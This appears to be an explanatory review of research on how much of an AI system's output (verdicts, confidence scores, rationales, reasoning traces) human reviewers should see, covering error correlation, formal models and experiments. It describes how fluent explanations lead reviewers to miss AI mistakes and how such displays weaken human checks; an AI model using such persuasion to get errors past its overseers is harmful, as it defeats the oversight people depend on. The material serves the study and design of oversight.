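# Withholding AI confidence scores and explanations from human reviewers

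## What reviewers are shown, and what independent errors means

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, courts and AI developers use it or are trying it out. The reviewer is a safeguard only to the extent that they catch the AI's mistakes. Designers of review software must decide how much of the AI's output to show. A common instinct is to show the verdict with a confidence score and an explanation, so that the reviewer can judge how far to trust it. Because this display may lead reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes, some researchers have proposed withholding part or all of it.

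### One review task and the layers of its display

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked human raters to judge whether individual sentences in answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. A separate AI model, trained for fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they bore on each claim, and rated the sentence. The researchers ran this model 50 times on each sentence. They used the most common rating among the valid runs as the model's answer, and the share of valid runs that gave that rating as its confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

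Suppose an AI checks a sentence that gives the year a bridge opened. The *recommendation* is the AI's verdict alone, "Inaccurate". The *confidence score* is a number or word indicating how likely the AI is to be right on this case, such as "low (65%)". The *rationale* is any account of why the AI gave its verdict. For the bridge, it would be a short paragraph comparing the stated year with the sources. Other tools give a rationale by highlighting features of an image, listing similar past cases, or showing a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a language model produces before its answer. *Evidence* is the source material the AI found, such as search results and verbatim quotations, without the AI's verdict or argument.

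In practice, showing reviewers one layer can reveal another. A rationale nearly always reveals the recommendation, so hiding only the recommendation hides very little. Even a tool that gives no verdict can suggest one. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analysed software that marks suspicious regions on breast X-rays. Its designers meant each mark only as a prompt to look, and users received emphatic warnings against treating the tool as a diagnosis or skipping unmarked regions. The warnings make sense because users can easily assume that an unmarked region is clear.

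*Partial disclosure* means showing reviewers some of these parts and hiding others, or showing them later or to other people. A confidence score can also be useful without being shown to anyone, as in *routing*, where software uses the score to decide which cases go to a human. Jain and colleagues, for instance, kept the AI's rating for most sentences and gave people the 280 on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

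### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* means doing worse with the AI's help than without it on the cases the AI gets wrong. Jain and colleagues test for it by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences their assistant rated wrongly.

A measure of overreliance should account for what reviewers would have decided without the AI, but many definitions leave this out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. Under that definition, a reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone counts as overreliant, although the AI changed nothing. Other researchers ask each person for a first answer, then show the AI's advice, and count only the switches from right to wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes this method and notes that it can't detect reliance when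 the first answer already matches the advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) instead compares separate groups of assisted and unassisted reviewers, using a tool for checking court rulings against parties who never responded to a lawsuit. It counts the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. There were some such cases, though assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

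*Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is correct. A reviewer who never looks at the AI's output cannot overrely on it, but also gets no help from it.

### Joint error and error correlation

Reliance describes how a display affects the reviewer, while the *joint error rate* is the share of all cases that both the AI and the reviewer get wrong. If the verdict is yes or no, these are the cases in which the reviewer approves an AI mistake. With more than two possible answers, the AI and the reviewer can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement may still alert someone to the problem.

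*Error correlation* says how much more often the two are wrong together than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Let p be the AI's error rate and q the reviewer's. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on a fraction pq of cases. The gap between the actual joint error rate and pq is the covariance of the two sets of errors, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call excess joint error. Dividing that gap by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation r. Rearranged:

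joint error = pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The errors are independent when r = 0. A negative r describes the ideal checker, who tends to be right where the AI is wrong. Usually r cannot reach 1, because the joint error rate cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. With error rates of 10% and 20%, r can be at most about 0.67.

When errors are rare, a correlation that looks negligible can make joint errors much more common. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where clinicians err on 9.5% of cases, a language model errs on 7.5%, and both err on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% rate is 2.1 times as high, even though the correlation is only about 0.10.

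### How accuracy can rise while checking gets weaker

Suppose an AI errs on 10% of cases and an unaided reviewer errs on 20%, independently of the AI. Suppose also that when the reviewer sees the AI's reasons, they are persuasive enough that the reviewer errs on 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but on only 10% of those it gets right.

| Per 1,000 cases | Reviewer unaided | Reviewer sees the AI's reasons |
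|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 |
| AI wrong, reviewer right | 80 | 50 |
| AI right, reviewer wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both right | 720 | 810 |
| Reviewer's total error | 20% | 14% |
| Share of AI errors that get past the reviewer | 20% | 50% |
| Error correlation r | 0 | about 0.35 |

The reviewer's total error rate is now 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14. The joint error rate is 0.05, where independence would give 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014. Dividing the difference, 0.036, by √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.104 gives a correlation of r ≈ 0.35.

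So the reviewer has become more accurate overall but a worse check on the AI. This happens because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong. Its reasons remove 90 errors on the 900 cases it gets right and add 30 on the 100 it gets wrong. A better AI would make the harm even harder to see, since its mistakes would count for less in the reviewer's overall score. Some studies look only at that score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that does not measure reliance and instead tests whether the human and the AI together do better than the human alone, a test that the display in the table passes.

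Whether the display is an improvement depends on what happens when the reviewer and the AI disagree. If the reviewer's verdict stands, the display helps by lowering the error rate from 20% to 14%, although the AI alone would have erred on only 10% of cases. But suppose the organisation sends disputed cases to an independent second person, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for clinicians. Then a mistake by either the reviewer or the AI alone gets another look, and only errors they share go unnoticed. The display reduces the number of disputed cases from 260 to 140, but it raises the number of unnoticed errors from 20 to 50.

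Correlation can also rise without any harm. Suppose the reasons had cut the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 5% on cases the AI got right and left it at 20% on cases the AI got wrong. The reviewer would miss no more AI mistakes than before, but r would rise from 0 to about 0.18 because a larger share of the reviewer's remaining errors would be on cases the AI also got wrong. A higher r therefore does not by itself establish overreliance, which has to be measured directly on the cases the AI got wrong.

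Shi and colleagues found the table's pattern in real data. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive or a household robot's task unsafe, and took the most common answer of three raters per item. In one form of assistance, a Gemini model split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. This assistance raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items that Gemini got wrong alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These percentages imply that the joint error rate rose from about 23% of all items to about 29%, and r from 0.41 to roughly 0.68. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

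### Shared difficulty and the influence of the display

The correlation in that study was already 0.41 before raters received any assistance. Two parties who never see each other's answers can still err on the same cases because some are hard for both.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, and used six image generators to make 1,200 fake counterparts. In one experiment, 136 lay people each judged 20 images as real or synthetic. In another, four AI models judged all 1,400. People's correctness correlated with each model's at between 0.26 and 0.34, even though no participant saw a model's answer.

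Much of the shared difficulty seems to come from the generators. People caught 93.0% of the fakes from the easiest generator, and the models averaged 97.6%. On fakes from the hardest, people caught 48.5% and the models averaged 5.9%. The correlation isn't higher because people and models also fail in different ways. People rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, while the models rejected none. The photographs people rejected included about half of the real receipts, where creases and crooked print looked suspicious to them.

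Tan and colleagues describe the human and model errors as largely uncorrelated, which seems to understate how often they coincide. The human majority and the model majority were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the human majority was right on another 18.8%, and only the model majority was right on 10.4%. The error rates were therefore 25.6% for people and 34.0% for models. If those errors were independent, both majorities would be wrong on about 8.7% of images, and the actual rate is almost double that.

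Still, people are much more independent of the models than the models are of one another. The models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and all four missed 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 9.9% if their errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models. The gap may also widen, since Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. This is a fair reason to want a human check and to protect whatever independence it has.

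The other cause of correlated errors is display influence, which is any change in the reviewer's errors that comes from seeing the AI's output. This includes both deferring to the AI and double-counting information that the reviewer and the AI already shared. Withholding can remove only this influence. It returns the joint error rate to its unaided level but doesn't make cases that are hard for both any easier.

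The clinician's answer can also influence the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Preventing this would require hiding the clinician's answer from the AI, since hiding the AI's output from the clinician would have no effect on it.

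The two causes are easy to confuse in data. Strigini and colleagues warn that when readers tend to fail where the machine fails, the machine may be misleading them, or the sample may mix easy cases with hard ones. In an invented example, a fifth of cases are hard, and the AI errs on 42% of them and the reviewer on 60%. On the rest, the AI errs on 2% and the reviewer on 10%. Within each group the errors are independent, and the reviewer sees nothing from the AI. Overall, the AI errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%, as in the unaided column of the table. But the joint error rate is 5.2%, so the reviewer misses 52% of the AI's mistakes, which is about as bad as with the persuasive display, even though there is no display to withhold.

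### Why agreement cannot show whether anyone is checking

Organisations can easily record how often reviewers agree with the AI, but even a very high agreement rate does not show whether they are reviewing well or rubber-stamping. Suppose again that the AI errs on 100 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides only those 100 and so agrees with the AI 90% of the time. A reviewer who pays no attention and overrides one case in ten at random also agrees 90% of the time, but lets 90 of the 100 mistakes through.

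Accurate judges often agree even when their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of cases. The standard correction, error consistency, takes the share of cases where both judges are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance at their accuracies, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Computing it requires labels showing which verdicts were right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a paper on AI models overseeing other models, notes that these labels are missing in deployment, where oversight matters most.

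Even when the right answers are known, a corrected figure cannot show whether reviewers deferred to the AI or the same cases were difficult for both. That requires knowing what the reviewer would have said without the AI. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record the clinician's own diagnosis before revealing the model's, score both against a reference standard, sort the cases into the four cells of the table above, and then repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model. They suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if the joint error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts, and requiring more cases if the confidence interval includes that threshold. The test needs a large sample. At the error rates of their hypothetical hospital, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

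## Formal models of when the AI's information helps or harms a reviewer

### The argument for showing everything

The strongest case against withholding comes from decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes this theorem as a cornerstone of the field. Good's result implies that a reviewer who combines evidence perfectly never does worse, on average, by seeing more of the AI's output.

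The proof is short. A reviewer who can't see the output must choose the verdict that is best on average over everything the AI might have produced. A reviewer who can see it may choose a different verdict for each possible output. They could still give the same verdict every time, so having the choice can't hurt them. If v is the AI's output and u(a) is the payoff of verdict a, then

E_v[ max_a E(u(a) | v) ] ≥ max_a E(u(a))

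This holds even for an unreliable AI, because a perfect reviewer knows how often it errs and discounts it accordingly.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the same theory to rationales. They consider a rationale that software computes from the case and the recommendation, such as a map of the regions of a chest X-ray that drove a risk score. A perfect reasoner who already has the X-ray and the score learns nothing from the map. If the AI used only the X-ray, such a reasoner learns nothing from the score either.

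A perfect reasoner in this sense knows exactly how likely disease is given any possible X-ray, and so has no use for a rationale. Physicians don't have this knowledge, so a map may help them notice something they would have missed. But Good's theorem rules out harm only for perfect reasoners, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a rationale harms physicians.

### How the guarantee can fail

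Real reviewers may count evidence twice when they and the AI have noticed the same thing, give the AI too much or too little weight, or look less carefully once they have seen its answer. Even a flawless reviewer's judgement may be used in a later step, such as a vote, that needs it to be independent of the AI's.

A reviewer who puts in less effort when shown the AI's answer may be acting rationally. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or works the case out, which takes effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, who is right 90% of the time alone, while the AI is right 85% of the time. If the effort of working a case out outweighs the expected gain of 0.05, the reviewer does better by accepting the AI's answer. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the reviewer is better off. But the organisation loses, because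 it gets decisions that are 85% accurate when the reviewer could have reached 90%. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions. Hiding the recommendation is a blunter remedy, because it removes the option of accepting it.

Votes need to be separate because showing every reviewer the AI's reasons can make the majority less accurate, even when it makes each reviewer more accurate. The imaginary reviewers of the previous section err on 20% of cases unaided and on 14% when they see the AI's reasons, although they then err on half of the cases the AI gets wrong. If seven of them vote on each case without influencing one another, the majority is wrong on about 3.3% of cases when they work unaided and on about 5.2% when they all see the AI's reasons. With the reasons, the majority errs on half of the cases the AI gets wrong, and adding voters doesn't reduce that share.

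### Counting shared evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models double counting and misplaced trust. A reviewer answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely at the outset. The evidence consists of separate cues, each pointing noisily towards the truth. The reviewer and the AI each have some of these cues. Each party's *capability*, τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, is the number of cues it has times how informative each cue is.

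Each party adds up its cues into a signal, ℓ_H or ℓ_A, which is its log-odds that the answer is yes. A party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where τ is its capability and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A capability of 2 means 84.1% accuracy, and 0.5 means 69.1%.

The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the reviewer already has. After seeing the AI's signal, the reviewer answers yes if a weighted sum of the two signals is positive. Two traits of the reviewer determine the weights:

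- *Awareness* runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the true overlap that the reviewer allows for. Treating the signals as independent, which is awareness 0, is called correlation neglect.
- *Trust*, β, multiplies the weight that the reviewer would otherwise give the AI. At β = 1 there is no discount, and at β = 0.25 the AI gets a quarter of that weight.

A reviewer with awareness 1 and trust 1 combines the signals ideally and is never less accurate than either party alone. A reviewer with awareness 0 simply adds ℓ_H and βℓ_A, and is right with probability

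Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2τ_H + 2β(β + 2λ)τ_A) )

Overlap appears only in the denominator, where it adds noise, because a misleading cue that both parties hold now enters the sum twice.

A reviewer with capability 2 is 84.1% accurate alone. If the reviewer fully trusts an AI with capability 0.5 and there is no overlap, the expression inside Φ is 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.12, and accuracy rises to about 86.8%. With an overlap of 0.9, the expression is 2.5/√6.8 ≈ 0.96, and accuracy is about 83.1%, lower than without the AI, even though the AI is no less accurate.

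A weaker AI can do less damage because there is less evidence to double-count. At an overlap of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1, the reviewer's accuracy is about 83.7%. The harm is greatest at a capability of about 0.57, when the AI alone is right about 70% of the time. Above that capability, the AI's new evidence begins to make up for the double-counting.

For a reviewer with awareness 0, Kong and colleagues divide all combinations of AI capability and overlap into three regions, according to who is most accurate:

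- The human alone is best when λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A is below τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β.
- The team is best at intermediate capabilities, or at any lower capability if the overlap is small enough.
- The AI alone is best above a further threshold, which exists whenever there is any overlap at all.

In the example with overlap 0.9, the reviewer does better without the AI until the AI's capability reaches 1.6, or 81.4% accuracy. The two together then do best until the AI reaches about 85.0% accuracy, after which the AI does better alone. In this narrow range, the AI's help raises the reviewer's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

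If the same reviewer gives the AI only a quarter of full weight, the harm at overlap 0.9 disappears and accuracy returns to about 84.1%. But the reviewer also makes less use of the AI's new information, so accuracy at zero overlap is 85.4% instead of 86.8%. Even so, too little trust never makes hiding the AI's output worthwhile by itself in this model. With no overlap, a reviewer would have to give the AI more than twice its proper weight before hiding could help.

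At an overlap of 0.9, even an ideal reviewer would give the AI's signal only about an eighth of the weight of their own, and would gain less than 0.05 percentage points from using it. So when overlap is high, a designer loses almost nothing by hiding the AI's output, whatever the reviewer is like.

Making an AI more capable does not necessarily reduce its overlap with the reviewer. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the share of the pool that the reviewer has. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to supply what people miss, which could improve the team even if the AI became no more accurate.

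### Better reviewers can still be weaker checks

Kong and colleagues judge every arrangement by the accuracy of the final decision. Their model also implies how often the reviewer errs on the cases the AI gets wrong. This error rate matters more if the reviewer is there as a safeguard. The table gives both measures for the same example, with full trust and an awareness of 0.

| Overlap | AI's signal | Reviewer's accuracy | Share of AI errors that get past the reviewer |
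|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hidden | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0 | Shown | 86.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | Hidden | 84.1% | 29.8% |
| 0.9 | Shown | 83.1% | 42.7% |

At zero overlap, the reviewer has nothing to double-count and so matches the ideal reviewer in Good's theorem. Yet seeing the AI's signal still raises accuracy while letting more of the AI's mistakes through, as in the previous section's example. The full-information argument is therefore sound about accuracy, but it does not show that an informed reviewer is a better independent check. At an overlap of 0.9, even a reviewer who doesn't see the AI's signal misses more of its errors than at zero overlap, because the reviewer and the AI share misleading cues.

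### What the ChatBench data show

To estimate these quantities, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Kong and colleagues analyzed only cases in which the worker gave an answer and a confidence level before seeing the AI's response, and the AI gave a definite answer. That left 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers.

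AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285). With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for the AI alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 78.7% it scored alone.

These workers' overlap with the AI was probably far below the level at which the AI does harm, which is about 0.86 given how much they trusted it. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and a second method gives 0.48 and 0.37. The two methods give different answers about which AI overlaps more with people. The preferred method also puts awareness at 1, while the second puts it at about 0.3, so we can infer little from the data about how much double counting occurred. Overlap seemed to depend on the subject. It was about 0.20 in mathematics,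 where people and AI presumably use the same procedures, and about zero in moral reasoning.

The workers still missed most of the AI's mistakes. The published counts imply that the two models gave about 356 wrong recommendations in this sample and that the workers ended with the right answer on 125 of them, so they were wrong on about 65%. It is unclear how much the AI's responses contributed to the workers' errors without their first answers to the same questions, but low average trust in the AI evidently does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes.

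The estimate of a quarter also needs careful interpretation. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's signal by having each model answer each question up to 50 times and taking the share of correct answers. Workers saw only one response and not that share, so they couldn't know when the AI would have been right every time. Some of what the formal model counts as too little trust may be sensible caution about an answer whose reliability workers couldn't judge.

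### Choosing which cases to show

Since reviewers' habits vary and are hard to determine, a designer may prefer to measure directly when the AI's output helps. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) define the value of information for a type of case as reviewers' expected error without the AI's support minus their expected error with it. If the value is negative, the software should hide the support. If the software may show support in only a limited share of cases, the best policy shows it where the value is highest. One person can't judge the same case afresh under both conditions, so the method compares different people. Poor estimates could make the policy worse than never showing support, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse.

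The model in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) needs only one curve, V(x). Here x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, so 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy, the software should decide without a person.

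A designer can also use the curve to decide whether to hide x on the remaining cases. Suppose the software replaces half its 0.2s and half its 0.8s with an uninformative 0.5. People then perform at V(0.5) on those cases, instead of the average of V(0.2) and V(0.8). If V is convex (bowl-shaped), V(0.5) is never higher than that average, and full disclosure is best. If people make much less effort when they see a confident prediction, V may fall as x nears 0 or 1, and hiding some predictions or making them less precise could help.

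To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The estimated V was roughly convex. People were right 62% of the time when the AI was maximally uncertain. They would have done better by copying the AI's probability when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

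A second experiment, with new participants, tested the policies selected using the curve. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, including the cases that the software decided on its own. GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| | People judge every statement | Software decides the confident cases |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| People see no case-specific prediction | 68.9% | 74.7% |

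The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and fully disclose its probability on the uncertain ones. But once the confident cases were automated, disclosure added only 0.2 points of accuracy, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A designer who wants separate human judgements on uncertain cases could therefore hide the prediction with almost no loss of accuracy. When people had to judge every case, hiding it lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Automation also weakens oversight, because nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes.

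### Effort and overconfidence

Confident predictions reduced effort. Participants who saw a probability of 1 spent about 40% less time on the statement than those who saw 0.5. Some of those statements may have been easier, so the comparison with participants who saw no prediction is better evidence. Seeing the prediction cut the time by about 7 seconds when the AI's probability was above 0.75, and by about 1 second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75. The average reduction over all statements was nearly 4 seconds, from a base of about 48.

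Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort lowered the accuracy of people's own information by only 0.1 points on average. On the relatively rare statements that the AI rated below 0.25, the estimated loss was 2.7 points, with a wide margin of error. They contrast this with a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI predictions cut effort by nearly 40% and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. Whether reduced effort justifies withholding the AI's information seems to depend on the setting, and perhaps on how much of the work a person can skip.

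Participants underused the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how participants used the AI's probability would add only 0.1. Kong and colleagues' model has no separate term for overconfidence, so it is hard to tell whether the ChatBench workers had the same problem.

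The human contribution shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their curve for people with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, the model matched the database's labels on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people judged every statement while seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

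### What the models leave out

All these calculations reward correct decisions and give no extra weight to catching the AI's errors, so an organisation that sends disputed cases to a second person might choose different boundaries. Kong's and Agarwal's models also assume that someone can meaningfully measure the AI's reliability on each case. Agarwal and colleagues had thousands of labelled statements for calibrating GPT-4o, but many organisations don't have that much labelled data.

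Agarwal and colleagues also assume that only the probability x affects people's accuracy, which is unlikely to hold when human and AI information are strongly related. In their data, the correlation between human and AI assessments, given the truth, was only 0.13 to 0.20. Even so, people who saw no prediction did about 2 points better than the model forecast, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. Agarwal and colleagues report that Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found a bare binary recommendation worked better than full disclosure in a setting where the AI had all the information people had.

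These models' most serious limitation for deciding what to withhold is that they treat a persuasive text and a number as the same information. Kong and colleagues assume that a recommendation, a probability and a written explanation all convey the AI's signal equally well. Agarwal and colleagues assume that wording has no effect, and their participants saw only numbers. Neither model therefore provides a basis for choosing between showing only the confidence score and showing only the explanation.

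Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters. They simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question. The rule beat the real workers by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than them with Llama. For Llama, the researchers suggest that the workers gained something from reading the AI's responses and judging whether they made sense.

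If so, text can help reviewers reject bad answers. It could also do the opposite, if a fluent argument makes reviewers trust a wrong answer more. Kong and colleagues' model can't represent either effect because it uses one fixed number for trust in every case.

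## Experiments that add or remove the AI's reasons

To test whether a rationale helps people reject wrong recommendations, researchers give some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with a rationale. The most useful results are how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Most of these experiments have no group that works without the AI, so they measure the effect of adding a rationale to the recommendation, not overreliance in the strict sense.

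### Adding a rationale to a confidence score

By 2020 many studies had found that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that these studies shared a weakness, which was that the AI alone was more accurate than the people, whether or not they had its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the gap is this large, any display that gets people to copy the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

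Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In the first two, participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

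Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and others saw a rationale as well. For the reviews, the rationale was words or phrases that either software or one of the researchers had highlighted as supporting the recommendation. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote an argument of at most two sentences for whichever answer the AI recommended, so wrong answers also came with plausible arguments. Participants earned more for accuracy and learned after each item whether they had been right.

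Showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence score improved their accuracy on every task. On beer reviews, they reached 89%, compared with 82% alone and 84% for the AI. Adding highlights left them at 88%, and no kind of rationale significantly improved accuracy further on any task. Although average accuracy held steady, rationales that supported only the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, made them less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that rationales made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness", and later papers often repeat this.

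The evidence is mixed. On the book reviews, people who saw the same kind of rationale did about 5 points better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the feedback taught them to discount the AI. The significance tests cover overall accuracy, not the separate results for right and wrong recommendations.

Some participants saw reasons for both the AI's first and second choices. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this did less harm than one-sided reasons when the AI was wrong, but also helped less when it was right. Another version showed both sets of reasons only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Even when people doubt a recommendation, they still have to find the right answer.

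### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent paragraphs, which people may find more convincing than highlighted phrases. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such paragraphs on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to web pages. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct.

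| What people saw | Accepted Theta's right answers | Accepted Theta's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This is probably why participants who saw the answer alone accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

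Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. When the links were already there, it raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. The percentages imply a correlation between Theta's errors and the participants' of about 0.46 with the answer alone and 0.61 with the explanation. This is fairly clear evidence that an explanation can make reviewers' mistakes match the AI's more closely.

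When there was no explanation, the links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. On questions that Theta got wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% when they did not. People who click may already be more careful, so reading the web pages may explain only part of this difference. Kim and colleagues stress that the pages were real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages might make a wrong answer look more credible.

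Which display gives the higher accuracy depends on how often the AI errs. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would be right on 74.2% of questions with both the explanation and the links, and on 69.2% with the links only. As in the first section's example, the display with the higher overall accuracy would also lead reviewers to miss more of the AI's mistakes, 77 per 1,000 questions compared with 68.

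### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of rationale that language model users now see. The participants, who were high school graduates, judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted problems that participants could follow but not solve, so that their judgements would depend on what they read.

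The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and half of them were wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people, who each judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it.

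| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of correctness, but their figures don't support this for traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both, but the increase was more than three times as large for right answers.

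They also report that these rationales increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

Showing the trace also raised error correlation without apparent harm. The table implies that the correlation between the model's errors and the participants' roughly doubled, from about 0.15 with the answer alone to 0.30 with the trace, because participants rejected fewer right answers.

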